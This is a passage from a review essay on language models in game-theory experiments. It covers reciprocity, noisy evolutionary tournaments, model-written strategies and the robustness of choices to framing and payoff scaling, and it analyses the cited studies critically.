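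Huynh and colleagues then had one model play with five scripted partners. If the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach, and if they always gave 4 units, it would be reached without the model's help, so in both cases the model should have given nothing. Claude gave about 8 units with partners who gave nothing and 15 with generous ones, which looks like rough reciprocity. Luna gave less with generous partners (4.5) than with those who gave nothing (8.5), which is closer to free-riding. Qwen gave most with partners who gave nothing, about 30 units, including 12 after the target had become unreachable. In every model except Grok, the type of partner explained most of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained almost none.

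Qwen also tended to stop contributing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its money. When the pool was short of the target by exactly one round of equal shares, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. As a result, only 2% of all-Qwen groups reached the target. Groups of six Gemini players always reached it, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player did so in only 11 of 30 games.

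### Response or script

Han and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of how strongly a model's next move depends on its partner's last move (reciprocity) and on its own (persistence). They collected 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which each of five commercial models played a copy of itself. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only modestly so in Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen3 235B.

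The study's design probably exaggerates how much models repeat their own last move. Each player's prompt said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and the analysis pooled games with both instructions. In the pooled data, a model that settles on one move for each instruction will seem to be copying its own last move. This matters most for Qwen, whose cooperation rate differed by at least 68 points between the two instructions, though it cooperated more when told to be selfish. But a model that chooses its move from the instruction, whatever its partner does, is still following a fixed rule.

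The evidence suggests that most of these models don't follow a fixed script. Claude Haiku, GPT-5.6 Luna and several small reasoning models clearly change their play depending on the partner, and the gap of almost 90 points that Affonso found in Claude Opus 4.6 is close to tit-for-tat. Llama 3.1 8B, Grok in the shared-risk game and Qwen in its final rounds seem closer to following a fixed script.

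The models are much worse at adjusting to the conditions that make reciprocity worthwhile. GPT-4 ignored the number of rounds left, Qwen3 8B calculated as if each round were the last, and most models in the shared-risk game contributed the same amount whether the danger was slight or severe. We would expect this if the models had learned the outward form of reciprocity from text without learning when it is worthwhile. It fits less well with the idea that they calculate future payoffs, although Qwen3 8B came closer to doing so after being given one sentence about the total score. Most of these models are small or built for speed, so the strongest reasoning models may not need such a reminder.

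## Language-model strategies in evolutionary tournaments with noise

When errors are common, more defections are accidental, so an agent whose reciprocity fits its environment should forgive more often. Several studies put language models into evolutionary tournaments, in which high-scoring strategies gain copies and the others die out. Some of these tournaments add random errors.

### What one error does to tit-for-tat

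Two tit-for-tat players who make no errors always cooperate and earn 3 points each per round. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) describes how a single error ends this. Suppose Ann means to cooperate but defects by mistake. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation. They keep swapping roles, each earning 5 points one round and 0 the next.

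During this alternation, one player intends to cooperate and the other to defect in each round. The next error makes both cooperate again if it flips the defection, or both defect if it flips the cooperation. Mutual defection lasts until another error restarts the alternation. The two kinds of error are equally likely, so over a long game the players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. All four outcomes are equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as they would earn by tossing coins.

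Making errors rarer postpones this decline but leaves the long-run average the same. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically however low the noise. The length of the game therefore matters. If each player errs on 1% of moves, a ten-round game has an 82% chance of containing no errors, while a 1,000-round game contains about 20 errors on average.

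Molander also showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, but it also answers a defection with cooperation with some probability *g*. The payoffs limit how large *g* can safely be. A player who defects once against this strategy gains 2 points, by earning 5 instead of 3. If the player then goes back to cooperating, the partner retaliates in that round with probability 1 − *g*, which costs the player 3 points. In a game that is almost certain to continue, a single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

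3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2,

which means that *g* can be at most one third. Constant defection earns 1 + 4*g* per round, which stays below 3 until *g* reaches one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

When players forgive one defection in three, a run of alternating defections lasts three rounds on average, counting the round with the error. Two such players each average 2.97 points per round at a 1% error rate and 2.74 at a 10% error rate.

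This generosity suits an environment of mostly cooperative players who make mistakes. Against a player who always defects, generous tit-for-tat earns only 0.67 points per round, while the defector earns 2.33. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a noisy tournament in which generous strategies did well and tit-for-tat did poorly. But generosity may need help to get started. In a simulation that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, strategies close to constant defection spread first, then tit-for-tat displaced them, and then generous tit-for-tat took over. Discover magazine described the nice players as depending on less nice ones that later disappear.

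A rule can also use the error rate. One of Hutter's strategies counts how often the partner has defected after cooperation, and forgives as long as errors could plausibly explain the count. It outscored generous tit-for-tat against a library of 239 strategies, especially when errors were frequent.

### Tournaments in which models choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. Six began with 24 agents, two each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a random player and a Bayesian program that estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing. The seventh began with 20 agents, four each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player.

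Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every agent played every other. After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which the prompt stated, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. Between phases, the number of copies of each strategy changed according to the rule

new copies = old copies × (strategy's score per move ÷ average score of all strategies)².

The software rounded the result for each strategy, so a strategy died out if its result fell below 0.5. The software then added copies of the best strategy or removed copies of the worst to keep the population size constant.

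The table shows four tournaments with the more advanced pair of models. Each model started with two copies.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation | Copies in last phase | GPT-4o mini, cooperation | Copies in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |
| 10%, random player kept in | 84% | 3 | 87% | 2 |

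Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and adaptable, and OpenAI's models as trusting and rigid. Claude, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving. It cooperated 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude and GPT-4o mini were both above the one-third limit, so a calculating partner could have exploited their generosity, though few of their partners did.

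Only the condition with a 75% chance of ending after each round clearly tests whether a model adapts to the expected length of a match. At 10% or 25%, another round is likely enough that cooperating with a tit-for-tat player scores higher than constant or alternating defection, so GPT-4o mini was right not to become much less cooperative at 25%. At 75%, defection scores higher. Gemini switched to it almost completely, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out by the third phase.

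The populations are less informative than the cooperation rates, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and a single run can mislead. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, but another entry won 31% and might have become the famous strategy with different random numbers. So if one model finishes with three copies and another with two, that is weak evidence that the first plays better, though a result of 16 to none is very unlikely to be chance.

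Rounding also hides differences in score. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. In the 25% tournament with the advanced models, no strategy gained or lost copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this condition an "equilibrium sweet spot", but the scores may have been too close to change the rounded counts.

None of these tournaments had errors in execution. The run that kept reintroducing a random player came closest, and both models forgave more in it than in the ordinary 10% run. After being exploited, Gemini cooperated 11% of the time, up from 3%, and GPT-4o mini 23%, up from 16%. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to the noisier environment. But the ordinary run had just as many random players, six over the five phases, because they took several phases to die out. Forgiving a random player is also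 a mistake, since its next move doesn't depend on what its partner does. Forgiveness helps when a reciprocating partner has defected by accident, which these tournaments hardly tested.

### Whether the models reasoned or recalled

The models wrote a short rationale before each of their nearly 32,000 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these rationales show reasoning rather than recall of the large literature on the prisoner's dilemma. They point out that no model could have read about matches against these opponents with these random endings. The models therefore can't have been replaying remembered matches, but they could still have been applying a remembered rule such as tit-for-tat, which involves no reasoning and beat programs its author had never seen.

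They also argue that models relying on the same literature would have played alike. But two models can take different lessons from the same texts, and post-training can make one of them more cooperative.

The rationales are better evidence. Two other language models classified a 10% sample of them, and where the two agreed, 95% of Gemini's rationales and 76% of those from OpenAI's models mentioned the horizon. In the 75% condition, only one of Gemini's classified rationales mentioned the horizon and ended in cooperation. Gemini had calculated there that the match would last four rounds on average, but the correct figure is 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the calculation shaped the move, since a correct one would probably have led to defection. That is plausible, but Gemini also recommended tit-for-tat in the same rationale because it "has proven to be highly effective", so it was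 recalling the literature as well as calculating.

A rationale and a move can also agree because the same tendency produced both. A direct test would be to change the rationale, for example by correcting the expected game length, and see whether the move changes. Gemini's switch to defection shows that it was not following a fixed habit of cooperating first. But textbooks also recommend defecting when a game is nearly certain to end, and all seven tournaments used the textbook payoffs. If unfamiliar payoffs shifted the point at which cooperation stops being worthwhile, recalled advice and calculation would lead to different moves.

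### Strategies written before the game

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) included errors in execution. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies in ordinary language, which GPT-4o then turned into code. The prompt asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy, and they collected 25 of each.

They repeated this with three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly, and a "refine" version also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. A "prose" version disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in the noisy condition each player's move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

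With a 10% error rate and games this long, we can calculate what simple strategies earn against copies of themselves and compare that with what the models' cooperative strategies earned against one another.

| Strategies playing each other with 10% errors | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 2.74 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 |
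| Always defect | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o's cooperative strategies (default / refine / prose) | 2.62 / 2.61 / 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies (default / refine / prose) | 2.07 / 2.05 / 2.51 |

GPT-4o's strategies handled errors almost as well as generous tit-for-tat. Two of Claude's three sets of strategies did worse than plain tit-for-tat when there were errors, although they had earned 2.99 and 2.86 without them. Claude's strategies handled errors much better when the prompt described a realistic situation, perhaps because people's writing about negotiations discusses misunderstandings more than writing about game theory does. This fits the idea that a model has learned when to forgive in familiar situations but doesn't always apply that knowledge to an abstract game.

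### The Moran process

To see which strategies would spread, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. It starts with 12 agents, each of which is aggressive, cooperative or neutral. For every match, each agent randomly draws one of the 25 strategies of its type. After all the agents have played one another, the process picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total score. The copy replaces an agent picked completely at random. This repeats until all 12 agents are of the same type.

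If every type scored the same, each of the 12 original agents would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. A type's chance of taking over would then equal its starting share, which is 33% for four agents and 67% for eight. These percentages are the baseline for the results. For example, if eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, an aggressive takeover rate of 60% means that selection worked slightly against them.

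A cooperative minority can win because its members do so well against each other. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refined strategies, a cooperative agent scores about 16% higher than an aggressive one when there are no errors, based on the scores that Willis and colleagues report. This makes it 16% more likely to be copied. Aggressive agents took over in 50% of these runs. With 10% errors, the advantage shrinks to about 1%, and aggressive agents took over in 60% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance.

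Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive strategies by making deliberate defections look like accidents. Judging by these scores, a simpler explanation may be that errors disrupt cooperation among the cooperative agents until they earn little more than the aggressive ones. Either way, selection stops favouring cooperation, and whichever type starts with more agents usually wins.

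### Newer models

Two studies repeated this experiment with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an aggressive takeover, averaged over models and prompt styles, with the range in brackets.

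| | Equal shares, no errors | Equal shares, 10% errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% (4–19) | 23% (15–37) | 46% (35–66) | 57% (41–63) |
| Four newer US models | 13% (2–27) | 29% (14–40) | 42% (12–65) | 65% (52–77) |
| Four Chinese models | 13% (1–23) | 35% (25–44) | 42% (17–70) | 68% (55–80) |

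Without errors, all three groups of models wrote cooperative strategies that could resist aggression, often even when the cooperators were in the minority. With errors, this advantage mostly disappeared. Among the newer US models, aggressive strategies that started in the majority took over at a rate close to chance. The takeover rate exceeded 67% for three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, all with Gemini models, though the paper's text counts only two. One of the three, at 70%, could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 Mini with the default prompt resisted best, with a takeover rate of 52%.

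With equal shares and no errors, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of 12 combinations in the May study and 6 of 12 in the August study. In nearly all the remaining cases, the neutral type led by only a few points, and neutral strategies almost always cooperated too, so the difference does not show that the Chinese models are less cooperative. Aggressive strategies never came first in either study.

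With errors and an aggressive majority, the Chinese models look somewhat worse, since aggressive agents took over in more than 67% of runs for six of their 12 combinations. But the laboratories differed from each other more than the two groups did. Aggressive agents took over in 72 to 75% of runs with DeepSeek's strategies and in 55 to 63% with Kimi's.

The two studies also differ in who wrote the code. In May, each model converted its own strategies into code, so a model that planned well but programmed badly would have seemed to plan badly. In August, GPT-5.4 Mini converted all of them. As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert about a tenth of the strategies again, and the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because about nine tenths of the code stayed the same. With the new code, the cooperative type came first in nine combinations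 instead of six, so that count means little.

The results are less precise than the 500 runs make them seem, because all the runs for a given model, prompt and error condition drew on the same 75 strategies. If the same model wrote another 75, the results might differ by more than the variation between runs suggests.

Aggressive strategies can take over a population without reducing it to constant mutual defection. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies each earned 1.00 per round against each other, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After the model had criticised and rewritten them, they earned 2.43. Rewriting narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative scores in all four of the newer US models, and Zúñiga Bolívar warns that it could make aggression more viable. Willis and colleagues found that rewriting helped GPT-4o's aggressive strategies because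 it made them cooperate more. If the same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, its aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 23% partly because the strategies labelled "aggressive" had become less aggressive.

### Larger groups

Results are less favourable when many agents interact at once. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three 20-round group games. The prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective strategy, and each model wrote 512 of each for every game.

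The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two instructions. The users played in groups of 4 or 64, and after each generation they compared their scores with those of other users chosen at random. A user copied the other's choice half the time if their scores were equal, and was more likely to copy it the further the other was ahead. The table shows the population after about 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total score to 100% for the best.

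| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of this decline comes from the incentives. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back 2 points divided by the size of the group. The player gets back 0.5 points in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to consist only of collective users by chance. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of 4 and practically never in groups of 64. Users in these all-collective groups do well, so others imitate them.

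Reciprocity is also much weaker in these games because the players see only how many others cooperated in the last round. They cannot single out a defector, and if they stop cooperating, they punish everyone. The low welfare therefore does not contradict the results for pairs, where retaliation affects the player who defected.

The strategies themselves account for some of the failure. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 agents that all used Gemini's collective strategies reached only 50% welfare, even with no selfish agents present, although the same strategies did well in groups of 4. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies kept welfare high at every group size.

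Zúñiga Bolívar's May study cites this work as evidence that newer models make outcomes worse, but the work compares three recent models with no older ones. Selection can also increase cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in social dilemmas with added mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts, and reports that selection for better-performing agents then raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%.

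### Written strategies and actual play

A written strategy shows what a model can plan when it considers the whole game, and a user can read and test the plan before an agent acts on it. GPT-4o could write strategies that survive frequent errors, which plain tit-for-tat does not. The neutral strategies reveal the most about a model's own tendencies, because the prompt did not specify how cooperative to be. They were nearly as cooperative as the strategies the model was prompted to make cooperative.

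How the same model would play if it chose each move itself is harder to infer from a strategy it wrote as code. Willis and colleagues used code partly because models that pick one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as a partner who copies them. Code avoids this because it counts every defection in 1,000 rounds correctly. It also has no prompt to fill up with old defections, which made some models less cooperative in the experiments on visible history. And a program always carries out its rule, whereas GPT-4, when it chose its own moves, could predict a partner who took turns but fail to act on the prediction.

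Models may also rely more on recall when they write strategies than when they play. Even when the prompt disguised the game as a negotiation, the models recognised its structure and produced strategies from game theory. A model that writes down a forgiving version of tit-for-tat may be repeating advice researchers worked out decades ago. The advice is still useful, and a rule learned this way can fit its environment, but writing the rule down does not show that the model would forgive an accidental defection during a game.

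None of these studies had a model write a strategy and then play the same noisy game move by move. Doing both would let researchers measure how often the model departs from its own strategy, and whether it does so more often after an error.

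## Whether the same game in different words gets the same choice

The strategies Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a noisy prisoner's dilemma handled errors better when the prompt disguised the game as another situation, such as a trade negotiation. The model may have learned from such situations when forgiveness helps, or the wording may affect its choices regardless of what is at stake. Researchers can test the effect of wording by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the story, labels, language or option order. If the choices change, researchers still need to determine whether the new wording provided a reason for the change.

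### Measuring robustness

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two prompts payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs, apart from a change of labels. A model is robust to the extent that its choices stay the same across such prompts. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p* under one frame and *q* under another. Its score is then

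*R* = 1 − [*H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2],

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). *H* measures how unpredictable a choice is, from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for a coin toss. The score is 1 if the two rates are equal and 0 if the model always cooperates under one frame and never under the other. With more than two frames, the pair that differs most sets the score.

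Moderate changes lower the score only slightly, so a model whose cooperation rises from 9% to 32% still scores about 0.94. A high score also doesn't show that a model plays well, since a model that defects in every game scores 1 even when cooperating would earn it more. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore treat robustness and competence as separate properties.

### What a story implies

Two stories with the same payoffs can still carry different information. If the other player is a friend, the two will probably meet again, can probably trust each other and may care how the other does. Which of these should affect the choice depends on the game. Trust is no reason to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns more whatever the friend does. Expecting to meet again can be a reason, and so can caring about the friend, because the points leave out that part of what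 the player wants. But relabeling the cooperative option from A to B, or multiplying every payoff by ten, doesn't change the incentives.

Sensitivity to frames does not by itself make a model more brittle than a person, because people respond to frames too. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, cited by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, found that cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. In a ten-round version, students cooperated less when the instructions described a competition. Pairs of GPT-4 agents did the same, and the frame tended to affect them more strongly. When GPT-4 played against students, the frames mattered much less, and pairs with a supposed joint enemy cooperated most.

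### Friends and chief executives

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four one-round games in five settings, such as a meeting between two chief executives or a chat between two friends seeking a compromise. The games all used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2, but arranged them differently. Each model played each combination of game and setting 300 times.

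The table shows how often the models cooperated in the business setting and in the setting with a friend. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed these rates from Lorè and Heydari's published charts instead of running the models themselves, so the figures are approximate.

| Game | Which move earns more | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting, always | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
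| Snowdrift | The opposite of the other player's move | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | The same as the other player's move | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | Cooperating, always | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

GPT-4 cooperated with a friend almost every time in all four games. Trust could justify this in Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns more on average if the other player's chance of cooperating is above one sixth. But in Snowdrift, a self-interested player who trusts a friend to cooperate has a reason to defect, because defecting then earns 10 points and cooperating earns only 5.

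The two stories may have given GPT-4 different goals. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain its choices, it cited a shared objective of maintaining the friendship in the friends version of the prisoner's dilemma, and firms' aim of maximising profit in a business game. If so, it was solving two different problems, even though the points were the same. It also, oddly, treated the fact that the meeting would happen only once as a further reason to cooperate, although the lack of future rounds usually favours defection. These explanations are only suggestive, because they are a few examples that the researchers collected separately from the main runs.

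The robustness scores rank the models in a misleading order. GPT-3.5 comes first with 0.97, followed by Llama 2 with 0.73 and GPT-4 with 0.65. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank every departure from perfect robustness by 30% to be cautious, and without this step the scores would be about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.50. But GPT-3.5's choices changed little partly because it usually defected, even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting always earns fewer points than cooperating. One of its explanations for defecting treated 2 points as more than 3. GPT-4 played that game perfectly in both settings.

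### Thousands of generated stories

Five settings are too few to show which features of a story matter. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 6,000 stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, 100 for each combination of ten topics, three relationships between the players, and a real or imaginary world. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same Llama model then made the choices. Robinson and Burden told the models to disregard future effects, which removes one good reason for treating allies differently.

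Both models still cooperated more with allies than with enemies: GPT-4o did so 72% of the time with allies and 44% with enemies, and Llama 54% and 40%. The topic had a larger effect on Llama, which cooperated in 75% of the stories about twenty-first-century world politics and 26% of those about sport. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both real and imaginary worlds, but for some kinds of story the two rates were far apart. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one.

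These differences are weak evidence of brittleness because the stories describe the outcomes only in words, so a new story can change the payoffs a reader infers. In one example from Robinson and Burden, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms, with strict terms as the cooperative option. If the bank chooses flexible terms, the fund ends up "frustrated and concerned" if it chose strict terms and faces "significant challenges" if it chose flexible ones. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the second outcome is better for the fund, and that is unclear from the story.

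### Bare payoffs and realistic scenarios

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models play the same games when presented as stories and as bare payoff tables. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas, and gave each outcome a numerical payoff. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. The researchers gave 15 models the stories without the numbers, and each model played both sides.

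In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time and both defected 32% of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs for "Action A" and "Action B", both sides defected 91% of the time on average. Mutual defection is the self-interested equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

Most of the difference between the stories and the bare tables seems to come from the story itself rather than the numbers alone. Cobben and colleagues added the numbers to the stories and measured the effect in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a version of Snowdrift in which mutual defection is a disaster. Equilibrium outcomes rose by only 7.7 percentage points. The best outcome for the two players together became 10.6 points less common, with falls of 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and some other models. GPT-4o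 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly changed.

GPT-5.1 could identify the type of game in 96.5% of cases, yet in the prisoner's dilemma stories it reached mutual cooperation more often (44%) than mutual defection (27%), so failure to recognize the dilemma doesn't explain every model's cooperation. A better explanation is that the stories include consequences that the payoff tables omit. For example, an arms race in autonomous weapons endangers people who are not players, but the table shows only the two players' points. In the reasoning of four models, concern for collective welfare and AI safety was more common when the outcome was good for both players.

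A model that takes bystanders into account can thus cooperate in the story and defect in the table without contradicting itself, because the two prompts have the same formal payoffs but raise different moral questions. Models also differed widely in how much weight they gave to the moral question in the stories. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with itself in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. How a model plays abstract games is therefore a poor guide to how it will act in a realistic conflict, whether or not the model is brittle.

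### Labels and positions

In a cleaner test, Robinson and Burden gave the models every story twice, swapping which option was labelled A and which B. The swap changed 15% of decisions for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Cooperation usually fell when the cooperative option came second, so random variation probably doesn't explain all the changes, though some answers might have changed even if the models had seen the same prompt twice. For GPT-4o, the fall exceeded 30 percentage points in five of the 60 combinations of topic, relationship and world.

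In coordination games, the position of an option can be useful information. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, two players who cannot communicate must pick the same option. With the payoffs in the prompt, the models succeeded about 85% of the time. When the researchers randomised the order of the options, success fell by 10.5 points on average, by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and by 21 points for Qwen3 30B. Choosing the first option is a good rule only if both players see the options in the same order. The stronger models probably lost less because they relied more on what the options were.

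A small change in wording can also change the meaning. In the experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, an invitation to choose freely weakened the effect of defaults.

### Multiplying the payoffs

Standard theory predicts that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number won't change players' choices, because no option becomes better or worse relative to another. Han and colleagues tested this prediction in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of the same model, using ten different multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts in five languages.

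| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

For all five models, the gap between the lowest and highest of the ten rates was larger than chance would explain. Most of the change occurred at small or fractional payoffs. The models also changed in different directions, so an average over all five understates how much most of them changed.

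The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which the payoffs were penalties, and the story stayed the same when the penalties were scaled down. A player who puts a fixed value on loyalty should cooperate more when betrayal would save only a tiny penalty, but Grok mostly defected at the smallest penalties and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. Imitation of people does not obviously explain this either. Han and colleagues point out that the size of the stakes usually has a modest effect on people, mainly when the stakes are large compared with their income.

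Some models may have mistaken penalties for points. When the largest penalty was 1 or less, all five cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger penalties, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. To a player who reads the penalties as points, the cooperative option appears to earn more whatever the partner does, so a selfish player would choose it. Han and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish this mistake from other explanations, such as the way models split fractions into tokens.

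Within each model, the effect of payoff size also differed by a factor of about two between languages. This comparison is confounded because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the model to maximise a reward. Comparisons within one language avoid the problem, since the wording stayed the same at every payoff size.

### Changing the incentives

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied the incentives separately from the size of the payoffs. They used a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and cooperating alone earns nothing. The prompt also included a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own.

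Many models treated this percentage as the probability *s* that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *s* exceeds 50%. This reasoning is disputed because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other agent to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, following the standard argument for defection.

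Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the 50% similarity threshold, and the models' choices stayed much the same. The researchers then gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated. Defecting still earns more whatever the other player does, but mutual cooperation now earns 5, so the threshold falls to 20%. With a larger bonus, it falls to about 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B had needed a similarity of about 60 to 80% to cooperate fully. They now cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10 to 30%.

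These results don't contradict Han and colleagues', whose largest changes occurred near the low end of the payoff scale. Kundu and colleagues multiplied the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 3 and 10 but never shrank them. They took only ten samples per condition, too few to detect a change as small as Claude Haiku's in the other experiment. Their prompt told the models to reason first and to get the most points in a single round, with no crime story or personality. A plain goal and written arithmetic may be enough to make models ignore the units.

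When the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, the models usually filled in the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs from memory and calculated with those.

### Telling a sensitive heuristic from a brittle one

A heuristic is usefully sensitive to context if the choice shifts in the appropriate direction when a new frame changes the incentives, the information or the goal. It is brittle if the choice also shifts substantially when the frame changes none of these. Researchers have to test both kinds of frame on the same model, because a model that always defects passes any test of stability, and a model that follows every hint in the prompt will sometimes shift in the right direction.

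By this rule, Grok 4.20's cooperation in Han and colleagues' experiment is brittle. Its cooperation rate changed by 64 percentage points when only the units changed. A fixed concern for the partner is the only consideration that might have justified a change, and it would have moved the rate in the opposite direction.

In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 4 31B ignored the units and cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was larger. But when an equivalent difference score replaced the similarity score, it cooperated only if the difference was zero. It cooperated with an agent that was 90% similar but defected against one that was 10% different. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closer to passing, since it responded to the payoffs in the same way and cooperated only slightly less after the rewording. Gemini 3 Flash handled both changes well, but it also cooperated when told only that a similarity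 score existed and was unavailable.

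## Whether the behaviours come from pretraining or post-training

Most of the models whose choices changed with the wording had been through post-training, which could have created a habit, weakened it or changed when it appears. Some developers release checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved after each stage of training), so researchers can give the same test to each one. If the base model already has a habit, post-training did not create it. If the habit changes between two successive checkpoints, the training between them is probably the cause.

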